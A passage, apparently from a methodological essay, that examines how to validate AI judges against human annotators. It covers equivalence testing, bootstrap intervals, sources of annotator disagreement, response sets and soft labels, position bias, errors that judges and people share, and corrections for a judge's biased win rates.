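| Data set | Alpha, people only | Alpha with the AI | Alpha with random labels | Margin | p-value for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| PolitiFact | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.034 | 0.155 |

The AI passed on MovieLens and failed on PolitiFact, though it barely changed alpha on either. The PolitiFact figures don't really support He and colleagues' interpretation that AI can imitate people's taste in films better than their fact-checking. Even random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, well within the average margin, because replacing one of 43 people changes few of the votes. The margin also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.030. A smaller panel would have made the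 AI's effect easier to see.

The p-values can also be misleading because the formula treats the number of bootstrap repetitions as the sample size. Running more repetitions can therefore make a result look more certain without any new votes. On MovieLens, the p-values tended to fall as the team added repetitions.

AltRA-Test has an equivalence version that avoids this by using the spread of the repetitions directly. With the usual margin, it passed only 3% of the simulated judges that were better than people, compared with 98% for the one-sided version. It also needs more data. Even with a slightly wider margin, it passed an equally good judge only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300.

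Researchers sometimes treat passing a one-sided test as proof of equivalence. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) used the alternative annotator test on 29 items and concluded that an AI annotator was "statistically indistinguishable" from three people. The AI and all three people had given identical labels, so the description fits the sample, but the test only checks that the AI isn't too much worse. Even with 29 matches out of 29, the true disagreement rate could be almost 10%.

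An ordinary significance test can't prove equivalence. If a judge scores 60.5% and a person 62.7%, a non-significant result may only mean that the sample was too small to detect a difference.

### Intervals over items and annotators

A confidence interval for the judge's score minus the held-out person's is often more useful than a pass-or-fail result. To get one, a team can bootstrap the items, resampling them with replacement many times, and record the difference in scores on each sample. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval. The judge and the person should be scored on the same items, because hard items lower both scores and much of that variation cancels out in the difference.

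With H4 held out, the judge led by 22 points in the ten comparisons on the nine items with a gold label. Resampling those nine items gives an interval from −22 to 67 points, so we can't tell from these data which of the two is better. With 900 items in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 18 to 26 points.

That narrow interval would apply only to H4. The judge's lead ranged from 0 to 40 points depending on the held-out person, and adding items doesn't reduce this variation. To estimate how the judge would compare with new people from the same annotator pool, a team has to resample annotators as well as items. If a resample includes someone twice, the team must exclude both copies when setting the gold label used to score that person. Otherwise, it would partly be comparing that person's labels with themselves.

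Resampling votes within each item, as AltRA-Test does, is only a partial substitute. If the same three people vote on every item, each draw contains all three votes, and draws differ only in whose vote the judge replaces. The interval then gives little information about how three other people would have voted. Four people are too few to describe a pool well under any method, so a team that wants to generalise beyond its own annotators needs to recruit more people, even if each labels fewer items.

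## When annotators disagree for good reason

A held-out annotator who disagrees with the majority loses points whether they misread the question or understood it better than the other annotators. A team therefore needs evidence other than the score to learn why its annotators disagree.

Annotators disagree for four common reasons. They can be careless and click the wrong button. The instructions can be unclear, so one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. An item can have several defensible answers, for example when a user asks for a summary without specifying a length. Groups of people can also have lasting differences in what they know or value. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation, which follows a pattern that a model can learn.

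*Diverging Preferences* looked for the causes of disagreement between annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The level of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, and underspecified prompts in 20% and 22%. A single disagreement could have several causes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites these findings as evidence that annotation errors explain fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. But the "errors" category in *Diverging Preferences* covers mistakes in the AI's responses, such as invented facts, not careless votes by annotators. *Diverging Preferences* shows that most disagreements have a plausible reason, but it doesn't rule out carelessness as well.

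### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Same person votes again | Written reasons | Separate pools | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often changes | The writer later rejects them | No clear pattern | Screen or retrain annotators |
| Unclear instructions | Often stays the same | They use different criteria | May differ if the pools had different training | Rewrite the instructions and collect new votes |
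| Several defensible answers | May change | Other annotators accept them | Both pools split | Keep more than one answer |
| Lasting group differences | Stays the same | They appeal to different knowledge or values | Each pool agrees internally but not with the other | Report each pool separately |

The simplest check is to have annotators judge the same items twice. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged pairs of chatbot responses after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons the difference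 could be due to chance.

Two people who share the same preferences but each independently vote against them 20% of the time would agree only 68% of the time. This inconsistency also limits agreement between a person and an AI judge.

An annotator may change their vote because the choice was close, not because they were careless. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish people who have no opinion from people who form one on the spot, based on whatever they happen to notice. They suggest rewording the question to detect opinions formed on the spot, and changing the order of the responses to detect people who are answering with little effort. They also point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look consistent across repeat votes, even if the researchers meant something else.

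In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis of harm ratings, removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. A team that tries this should compare the result with removing the same number of annotators at random, since losing any votes will reverse some close majorities.

Written reasons can reveal mistakes that look like differences of opinion. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 sentence pairs by whether one sentence made the other true, false or neither. The annotators could choose more than one label per pair, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose. At least a month later, they saw everyone's explanations without names and judged whether each one made sense. Counting each label once per pair, they had given 878 labels. For 129 of these (15%), none of the annotators who had chosen the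 label still accepted their own explanation for it.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the original labels, 0.50 after removing labels that their own writers rejected, and 0.69 after instead removing labels that the other annotators rejected. As with the filtered HelpSteer scores, the last figure is poor evidence of reliability. After the writers checked their own labels, an average of 1.5 per pair remained, down from about 1.76. Many of the disagreements were mistakes, but many weren't. The team had chosen pairs that earlier annotators disagreed on, so both kinds of disagreement were probably more common than in ordinary data.

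The annotators may also have changed their minds because someone else's explanation was persuasive. Even without that, standards can shift between rounds. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), correlations between annotators' first subjectivity scores for 250 texts didn't exceed 0.24. When two of the annotators scored the texts again, their new scores correlated at 0.678, higher than either person's correlation with their own first scores. They seem to have settled on a more similar standard, which would make unclear instructions a likelier cause of the first disagreement than lasting differences in opinion.

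To find lasting differences between annotators, a team has to look for people who repeatedly vote together. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a statistical model to separate the effects of hard items, individual annotators and particular pairs of people. In its case study, some pairs consistently agreed and others consistently disagreed, which random mistakes wouldn't produce. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to filter out noisy votes while keeping disagreements between groups. Its method recovered the correct labels better than traditional methods did, but the test used synthetic data, where the researchers knew which disagreements were real.

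### Experts and crowdworkers

The ten invented comparisons show how much the choice of annotator pool can matter. Suppose H1 and H2 are experts and H3 and H4 are crowdworkers. On items 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10, the two experts agree with each other and so do the two crowdworkers. The two pools choose different labels on four of these seven items, including opposite winners on items 8 and 10. The judge matches the experts on five of the seven (71%) and the crowdworkers on three (43%).

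Jha compared the two pools on MultiPref in August 2026. They named opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 items where each pool was unanimous. The pools disagreed about as often when the models were far apart in quality as when they were close. On 246 similar items from MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and the experts they had recruited named opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

These reversals could occur even if experts and crowdworkers wanted the same thing. Suppose two experts and two crowdworkers all prefer the same response, but each independently votes for the other one 20% of the time. Both pairs will be unanimous on 46% of items, and on 11% of those they will pick opposite winners by chance. A better test would take every item with two votes for A and two for B, and count how often the two experts voted the same way. If the pools didn't matter, they would do so in a third of these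 splits. A higher share would be evidence of a difference between the pools.

Jha also tested three open-weight judges (two Qwen models and Gemma 4). On items where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, all three agreed more with the crowd's majority than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. On all items, the differences were between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and the confidence interval reached zero for two of the judges.

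The reason for this lean is unknown. Jha first blamed noise in the labels, but then more consistent judges should have leaned more, and they leaned less. Developers may have trained the judges on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha couldn't check this. The lean is small compared with other effects. When Jha changed only the output format, one judge gave the same verdict as before on 47.2% of 500 items. Still, a judge's agreement with "humans" depends partly on who the team hired, so the team should report the annotator pool along with the score.

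The six models in MultiPref ranked the same with either pool's labels, even though the pools disagreed. Reversals in favour of one model can cancel out reversals against it. But the stability was partly luck, because two of the models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimated a 38% chance that they would swap places.

A larger leaderboard has more pairs of models with close scores. Changing pools shifted the gap between two models with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If ten models are each 2.2 points from the next, each neighbouring pair has about a 20% chance of swapping. The chance that all nine pairs stay in order is roughly 0.8⁹, or 13%, which leads to Jha's estimate of a 0.86 chance of at least one change. For six models, the estimate is 0.28. The calculation assumes evenly spaced models and relies on shifts measured for only six models. A swap between two nearly equal models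 may also make little practical difference. Reward models are more exposed to wrong labels, because they learn from individual labels and an error on one item isn't always cancelled by an error on another.

### When one person sees several right answers

One annotator can also think that two answers are reasonable. "You people never learn" could be an insult or a joke between friends, and the instructions may not settle which reading to use. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Most studies use forced choice, which makes the rater pick one answer. Guerdan and colleagues prefer to collect a response set, which contains every answer the rater considers reasonable.

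Suppose people and two AI judges check 100 comments for toxicity. For simplicity, all the people agree. On comments where they find both answers reasonable, they pick "not toxic" if forced to choose, while Judge 2 picks "toxic".

| Comments | People's reasonable answers | Judge 1's | Judge 2's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| 30 | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
| 10 | Toxic | Not toxic | Toxic |
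| 30 | Both | Not toxic | Both |
| Agreement on forced choices | | 90% | 70% |
| Agreement on response sets | | 60% | 100% |

Judge 1 scores higher on forced choices, although it misses ten clearly toxic comments and never identifies a comment as ambiguous. Judge 2 interprets every comment as people do, but loses 30 points because it chooses differently from them on the ambiguous ones. A moderator who wants to hide anything that could reasonably be called toxic would need to hide 70 comments. Judge 1 would find only 30 of them, and Judge 2 all 70.

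The forced choices alone can't reveal this problem. If the last 30 comments had been clearly harmless, people would have made the same choices, and Judge 1 would really have been better. Guerdan and colleagues proved that, in their model, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the instructions specify what raters should choose whenever several answers seem reasonable.

Raters mark different sets of answers, so the framework records the share of raters who include each answer. If three out of ten people mark only "toxic", four mark only "not toxic" and three mark both, the shares are 60% for "toxic" and 70% for "not toxic", which add up to more than 100% because some people marked both. The judge answers each item several times, which gives it its own shares. The score is the squared difference between the two sets of shares, averaged over items.

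The final version of the study tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The researchers chose judges using different agreement measures, then checked how well each chosen judge filtered content and estimated how common a property was. Judges chosen with the standard forced-choice approach performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on a toxicity task when scored on forced choices, while Mistral Small, the best judge according to response sets, ranked seventh.

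The experiment's main weakness is that its human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate people's response sets. They assumed that some people who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and tried different values for that share. When the share was below about 20% to 30%, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets. The 31% loss is therefore an upper figure, and a typical team should expect a smaller one.

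The easiest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it when both answers are reasonable. If a team already has forced-choice ratings, it can collect both a forced choice and a response set (every answer the rater finds reasonable) on a small subset of items, then use these to estimate the missing response sets. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, 100 such items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. The estimate assumes that raters choose between reasonable answers in a similar way throughout the task. Marking every reasonable answer may also take raters more effort.

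In pairwise rankings, a rater can find either choice reasonable without finding the responses equal. They might think A is clearly better for a beginner and B is clearly better for a specialist. An "equal" button would hide this difference, so it helps to offer "depends on the user" as a separate option.

### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of votes for each answer. On item 6 of the ten comparisons, the four people's soft label is 25% A, 50% B and 25% "equal". Unlike a response set, a soft label can come from ordinary forced choices, so existing data are enough if the team kept every vote. But forced choices don't record whether an annotator also found the other answer reasonable, so a 50–50 split could mean that two groups firmly disagreed or that everyone found both answers reasonable.

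To score a judge against a soft label, a team needs the judge's own distribution, which it can estimate by running the judge many times. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of people who chose an answer and q is the share the judge gives that answer. The result is 0 if the distributions match and grows as the judge gives too little weight to answers that people chose. A simpler measure, squared distance, adds up (p − q)² over all the answers.

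Suppose people's votes are 60% A, 30% B and 10% "equal".

| Judge's shares (A, B, "equal") | Squared distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.26 | Infinite |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The first two judges would both match a majority label of A, but only the first reflects how divided people are. The third judge uses no information about the item, yet it scores better than the second on both measures. A soft-label score therefore needs a baseline too, such as a judge that gives every item the average distribution for the whole data set.

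KL divergence becomes infinite when the judge never gives an answer that an annotator chose, so teams often add a small amount to every share or use the related Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite. Guerdan and colleagues found that, among measures based on forced choices, KL divergence often identified the best judges when the human shares were p and the judge's were q. Swapping them gave worse results.

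Soft labels also need more votes than majority labels. With n independent votes, the observed shares differ from the true ones by an average squared distance of (1 − Σp²) / n. For the 60–30–10 split, this is 0.54/n, or 0.135 with four votes. Even a judge that reported the true shares exactly would average 0.135 against the observed shares, which is no better than the 0.13 that a judge that always gives the three labels equal shares would get against the true shares. With 100 votes, the error would fall to about 0.005.

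A single held-out annotator is a poor benchmark here, because one vote always puts 100% on a single label. A fair comparison uses a second group of people, with one person for each run of the judge.

### One gold label or several?

A single gold label is practical because many decisions need one answer. A filter either shows a response or hides it, and a benchmark with a right answer for every item is easier to use and check. Much disagreement also comes from mistakes, which the annotators in *VariErr NLI* admitted making in their own labels. Keeping those labels as if they were opinions would teach a model to imitate the mistakes.

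The case against majority vote is strongest when the same people are repeatedly outvoted. Suppose 60% of users always want short answers and 40% always want long ones. Majority vote will favour the short answer on every item, and a judge that does the same will score 100%, even though it is wrong for the same 40% of users every time. If the minority votes were instead random mistakes by different people, the majority label would serve everyone well, but the gold labels would look the same in both cases.

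*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" instead of "disagreement" because two different answers can both be right. *Diverging Preferences* found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed, even when the training data included every individual vote. A model trained on such rewards can learn to serve only one side. AI judges also consistently picked a winner on divisive items, which penalised models for reasonable behaviour such as asking a user to clarify an unclear request.

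*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) suggests deciding by the type of task. When the answer doesn't depend on personal beliefs or experience, researchers should treat disagreement as noise and fix it. When it does, they should record and study the disagreement. That is a sensible starting point, but tasks such as rating helpfulness involve both facts and taste, so a team should check its own votes as well:

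1. Ask annotators to repeat a sample of items and give a short reason for each answer.
2. If they reject their own answers or use different criteria, improve the screening or instructions and collect new votes. Then use one gold label.
3. If they accept each other's reasons, use response sets, or soft labels if only forced choices are available.
4. If stable groups disagree, make a gold label for each group and report the judge's agreement with each.
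5. If the final product needs one answer, choose it last, with a rule that reflects the cost of mistakes.

Suppose 30% of annotators consider a response harmful. A children's app might hide anything that at least 20% of people find harmful, while a research tool might hide only what a majority finds harmful. A soft label, which records the 30%, supports both decisions. With only the majority label of "harmless", the app's developers wouldn't know that the response passed their threshold for hiding it.

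## What agreement shows about the reliability of AI feedback

An AI judge that agrees with people 66% of the time may be error-prone or may apply a different standard, or people may also disagree with each other about the items. Measuring how often people agree with each other, and how often different AI judges do, helps to tell these cases apart.

| People with people | Judges with judges | People with judges | Likely explanation |
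|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The task is clear, though everyone may share some mistakes |
| Low | Low | Low | The items or the instructions are ambiguous |
| High | Low | Low | The judges are unreliable |
| Low | High | Higher than people with people | The judges are close to the human consensus, and single people make more random errors |
| Moderate | High | Lower than both | The judges share conventions that people don't |

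The last pattern is easy to misread because three models that give the same verdict aren't necessarily three independent pieces of evidence. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text. They might all label a document relevant because it mentions the topic, while people want one that answers the question. Their agreement would then show only that they apply the same rule.

### Four comparisons

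Four studies measured agreement among people and between people and AI judges on the same material. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science papers. *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges of Portuguese legal search results, and *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested AI judges of translations. Patwardhan and colleagues compared an automated grader with professionals for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work.

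| Study | Measure | People with people | Judges with judges | People with judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues, seven clearer tasks | Alpha | 0.61 | Not given as alpha | 0.47–0.64 |
| Nakamura and colleagues, seven less clear tasks | Alpha | 0.28 | Not given as alpha | 0.29–0.44 |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Quadratic kappa | 0.55–0.73 | 0.63–0.91 | 0.32–0.53 |
| Burkert and colleagues | Pearson correlation | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
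| Patwardhan and colleagues | Agreement with half credit | 70.8% | Not reported | 65.7% |

The rows use different measures, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

### When people and judges struggle with the same items

In the political science study, the three authors and 13 models each labelled 100 texts per paper, for example to spot negative campaigning or emotive rhetoric. They all used the same codebook, a set of written labelling rules. The ranges in the table leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse than the rest. The other models agreed less with people on tasks where people agreed less with each other.

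The models also disagreed with each other more often on the texts that divided people. On the clearer tasks, two different models gave different labels about 8% of the time when the three people were unanimous and 27% of the time when they split. In two-to-one splits, the models chose the majority label about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips.

Unclear rules caused some of the disagreement. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with more explicit definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and alpha among the three human annotators rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several models then agreed with the annotators at 0.54 to 0.64, although two of the smallest models did worse with the longer instructions. The annotators had written the new codebook and had already labelled the same texts, so new annotators would probably improve less.

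When both groups struggle with the same items, replacing the judge is unlikely to help much. A team should first rewrite the instructions and check whether both kinds of agreement rise.

### When judges agree mostly with each other

In the legal search study, by contrast, the human annotators agreed with each other more than with the AI judges. Four auditors from Brazil's federal audit court and three models rated 812 pairs of a search query and a document as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. Each model used two prompts, which made six judges. The lowest agreement between two auditors was 0.55, and the highest between an auditor and a judge was 0.53.

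The judges all labeled pairs "relevant" more often than the auditors did. They labeled 26% to 52% of the pairs irrelevant, compared with 57% to 67% for the auditors. Even among the 360 pairs that the auditors unanimously labeled irrelevant, GPT-5 mini gave the same label to only about half and DeepSeek-V3.2 to about three-quarters.

The highest agreement between judges, 0.91, is between GPT-5 mini's two prompts, so it mostly measures one model's consistency. The auditors also knew the collection, received a spoken briefing and saw each document's title and summary, with the option to open the rest, whereas the judges saw only the main text. Some of what looks like a convention among models may therefore come from how the study was set up.

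In the translation study, the AI judges and human raters had more similar set-ups. Models translated English sentences into another language and back. Three judges and three professional linguists, given the same examples and scoring rules, then rated from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning had survived.

Random errors lower all three correlations, so judges and people could correlate weakly even if they followed the same standard. Psychologists allow for this with the correction for attenuation:

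corrected correlation = r(people with judges) / √(r(people with people) × r(judges with judges))

The result is close to 1 if only random errors separate the two groups. For the translations, it is 0.65 / √(0.71 × 0.83) = 0.85, so random errors explain only part of the gap. The two groups seem to judge preserved meaning by slightly different standards, and the formula can't show which standard is better.

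Burkert and colleagues emphasise another figure, the 0.78 correlation between the judges' average and the linguists' average, and note that it is at least as high as the 0.71 between two linguists. The majority effect recurs here, because a correlation between averages is being compared with one between individuals. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the averages of two separate groups of three linguists would correlate at about 0.88.

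The judges' scores were also 0.21 points lower than the linguists' on average, but the difference varied by language. The judges scored 0.35 points lower for languages with a moderate amount of training text, such as Czech and Thai, and no lower for those with very little, such as Dzongkha. On this sample, the gap between the two groups of languages was therefore 0.35 points smaller in the judges' scores than in the linguists'. Burkert and colleagues nonetheless describe the difference between judges and linguists as a constant offset that doesn't affect the ranking of models.

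Comparing judges with each other wouldn't have revealed this offset. The team used such a comparison to test whether judges favour their own company's models, and found an advantage of only 0.025 points. A preference that all three judges share would not show up in that test.

### When a figure is missing

GDPval has no figure for agreement between judges, and its two published figures include half credit for "equal" verdicts. Each rater's verdict counts as 1 if the AI's work is better, 0 if the professional's work is better and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between a human verdict H and the grader's verdict A is:

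agreement = 1 − |H − A|

The same formula gives the 70.8% for two professionals. The gap of about five percentage points is more significant than it looks, because half credit makes chance agreement high. Two independent raters who pick each side equally often and call a share t of comparisons equal will agree (1 + t²)/2 of the time. If t is 10%, that is 50.5%. The grader's agreement would then be 15 points above chance and the professionals' 20, so the grader's agreement beyond chance would be only about three-quarters of the professionals'.

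This estimate is rough because weak models lose most of their comparisons, which raises chance agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and alpha less suitable because their verdicts have an order. But weighted kappa and ordinal alpha both handle ordered verdicts and would have made the rough estimate unnecessary.

The grader, which was built on GPT-5, also agreed less with professionals when judging the work of capable OpenAI models. The team links this to evidence that models favour their own responses. Average agreement over all models hides the problem, which would matter most to someone comparing OpenAI's best model with a competitor's.

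Healthcare studies usually don't report agreement among people. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and summarised the agreement between AI judges and experts.

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

These figures are encouraging, but they don't show how often the experts agreed with each other. A correlation of 0.48 on counselling responses could come from a poor judge or from experts who disagree about what makes counselling good. Teams may also be less likely to publish results for a judge that did badly.

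The choice of reference label also made a large difference. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%. Matching at least one expert is a very lenient test, because either answer passes when experts split on a yes-or-no question. Fernandes and colleagues report a similar measure for 135 pairs where the auditors' labels were a mix of "irrelevant" and "partially relevant". A random guess would have matched at least one auditor 67% of the time, and two of the six judges did worse.

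### Equal agreement, different errors

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models and careful people are "observationally equivalent", which leaves little reason to prefer human labels for their quality. Equal agreement is good evidence that a judge isn't much noisier than a person, but weaker evidence that the two make the same kinds of errors.

Suppose a new chatbot and an old one are equally good, so each truly wins half of their comparisons. People pick the true winner 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. An AI judge recognises 90% of the new chatbot's true wins but only 70% of its true losses, because it is biased towards the new chatbot's style. Overall, the judge is also right 80% of the time.

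| | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement with a person | 68% | 68% |
| Reported win rate of the new chatbot | 50% | 60% |

Agreement rates don't distinguish the people from the judge, but only the judge's ratings give the new chatbot a lead that doesn't exist. People's errors are random, so they favour each chatbot equally often and cancel in the average. Some of the judge's errors systematically favour the new chatbot, and adding more comparisons doesn't remove that bias.

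More votes per item have a similar effect. The majority of five such people is correct 94% of the time, but if the judge repeats its verdict on every run, the majority of five runs is still correct only 80% of the time. People lose this advantage if they share a bias.

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B as a judge to label how chatbots respond when a user challenges an answer. Across four kinds of label, the judge agreed with an expert 82.2% of the time on 320 responses, and two experts agreed with each other 77.5% of the time on 100 of them. By those figures, the judge looks at least as good as a second expert.

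One of the four labels records whether the chatbot maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and the expert and 0.54 between the experts, and Alnasser and colleagues take this as a sign that the distinction is hard for everyone. But the experts agreed on 69 of the 100 responses, and the judge matched them on only 44.9% of those, or about 31. On the other three labels, it matched the experts' shared verdict 84% to 96% of the time. The judge seems to use different thresholds from both experts for how much a claim was revised, and the similar kappas don't show this.

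It is useful to test an AI judge on items where human annotators agree. If the judge only makes random mistakes on hard items, it should do well on these.

### High repeatability with position bias

Asking a judge the same question again is also a poor way to find systematic errors. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges, and two had test–retest reliability above 0.95 despite a position bias above 0.10. Position bias here is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favored the response shown first, with every pair shown in both orders.

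| Judge | Test–retest reliability | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 |

Qwen 3 8B picked the first response either about 69% or about 31% of the time; the measure doesn't show which. Repeatability and position bias are different things, so their combination isn't the paradox Norman and colleagues call it: a judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly repeatable.

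The measure may also count "equal" verdicts as position bias. If it does, a judge with no preference for either position would score 0.19 by calling 38% of the pairs equal. Llama 3.3 70B's figures suggest that ties raised its score. Without ties, its position bias of 0.057 would require its verdict to flip on at least 11.4% of pairs, but the reported flip rate was 7.7%. The mismatch could also arise if the two tests covered different items. Flip rates and the share of "equal" verdicts would give a clearer picture of the two judges.

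### Mistakes that people and judges share

When two raters choose different answers to a question with two options, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy can't exceed (1 + agreement) / 2. If a person and a judge agree 85% of the time, their average accuracy is at most 92.5%. It could be far lower, because the agreement rate doesn't measure how often both are wrong.

Only items with known answers can reveal such mistakes. Two of the judges tested by Norman and colleagues matched people's preferences equally well on MT-Bench but performed very differently on JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct.

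| Judge | Matches people on MT-Bench | Correct on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |

JudgeBench has harder questions, so Llama's drop doesn't prove that people were wrong on MT-Bench. But a team choosing between these judges by their agreement with people would have seen almost no difference. People often can't check a difficult proof or program either, and may reward the answer that sounds right. When a weaker judge picks that answer for the same reason, measuring agreement counts its choice as correct.

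Human annotators and AI judges can make the same grammar mistakes. For a second task, Burkert and colleagues asked professional linguists to write sentences that would trick AI models, and suggested they draw on mistakes that native speakers and learners often make. One Czech sentence uses the wrong case after the verb for "avoid", by analogy with another verb of similar meaning. Three of five models accepted it. This mistake will appear many times in the training data of a judge that learned from everyday Czech, and ordinary speakers hired as annotators might accept the sentence too. Agreement between the judge and the annotators would then look like evidence that the sentence is correct.

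The models shared mistakes. Each language had 50 correct and 50 incorrect sentences, and at least two of the five models used to select the sentences had misjudged each one. The best two of the 53 models in the full test were right about 68% of the time. Qwen 3-235B did much worse than guessing, although it wasn't used in the selection, so its mistakes must have overlapped heavily with those of the five models. The models tended to err by accepting incorrect sentences rather than rejecting correct ones.

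These results come from deliberately difficult sentences. On items not selected to trick them, the same models did far better, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.94 between their answers and the correct ones. Li and colleagues found a similar drop in their healthcare review. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when checking ordinary medical concepts, but 0.24 when checking altered ones.

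Neither JudgeBench nor the grammar test measured how often ordinary annotators make the same mistakes. A team could measure this by adding questions with verified answers to the normal work and scoring both annotators and judges on them. Counting the questions that both get wrong gives a direct estimate of their shared errors, at least for the kinds of question that have verifiable answers.

### Correcting an average

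If a team knows how often a judge errs in each direction, it can correct the judge's average. Take the judge that reported a 60% win rate for the new chatbot, and that recognises 90% of true wins and 70% of true losses. The correction is:

true win rate = (observed win rate + share of losses recognised − 1) / (share of wins recognised + share of losses recognised − 1)

This gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%. As a check, out of 50 true wins and 50 true losses, the judge labels 45 of the wins correctly and 15 of the losses as wins, so it reports 60 wins in total. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

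The team has to estimate the two error rates from a sample with human labels, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the judge compares 5,000 pairs, and people label 200 of them chosen at random. A simpler method is to measure how far the judge's average is from the human average on those 200 pairs, and then shift the judge's overall average by that amount:

corrected average = judge's average on all items + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample

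If the judge's average is ten points too high on the sample, the corrected win rate is 60% − 10 points = 50%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 5,000 pairs | 60% | ±1.4 points |
| People alone, 200 pairs | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| Correction with the two error rates | 50% | ±9.2 points |
| Correction with the average difference | 50% | ±6.2 points |

The judge alone has by far the smallest margin, but its estimate is wrong. The first correction is less precise than using the human labels alone. The second is only slightly more precise than the human labels, because a judge that is wrong on one pair in five adds little information. If the judge recognised 95% of both wins and losses, the second correction would have a margin of ±3.4 points. Matching that without the judge would take about 830 human labels.

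Both corrections treat the human labels as the truth, so they recover the win rate the annotators would have reported, including any bias the annotators have. Some judges agree more with crowdworkers than with experts, so the size of the correction also depends on whom the team hires.

The judge's error rates must also be the same on the labelled sample as on the items the team wants to correct. Suppose a team measured the error rates on last year's chatbots, and the judge now recognises only 60% of the new chatbot's true losses. An observed win rate of 60% would then mean a true rate of (0.60 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 40%, but the old error rates would still give 50%. The GDPval grader's weaker results on capable OpenAI models show that this can happen. A team should label a fresh sample for each new system it wants to compare.

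A third limit is that some items have no single correct label. Nakamura and colleagues point out that many existing correction methods assume there is one, and propose reporting a range for the win rate instead. The lower end counts every ambiguous item as a loss, and the upper end counts it as a win. If 100 of 1,000 comparisons are ambiguous and the new chatbot wins 450 of the rest, its win rate is between 45% and 55%.

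The method estimates how many of the 1,000 comparisons are ambiguous without having people review them all. It uses disagreement between models as a first guess, and people then review a random sample to correct it. If the models disagree on 12% of the sample but people find 20% of it ambiguous, the estimated share for the whole data set rises by eight points. The random sample is essential because models that share a convention will agree on some items that people find ambiguous. The range assumes that the labels on the clear items are right, although one version of the method relaxes this assumption. If many items are ambiguous, the range may be too wide to be useful.

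### Average scores and training labels

Fernandes and colleagues also used each judge's labels to rank 15 search systems and compared each ranking with the one from the auditors' combined labels. One of their measures, mean reciprocal rank, depends on how high the first relevant document appears.

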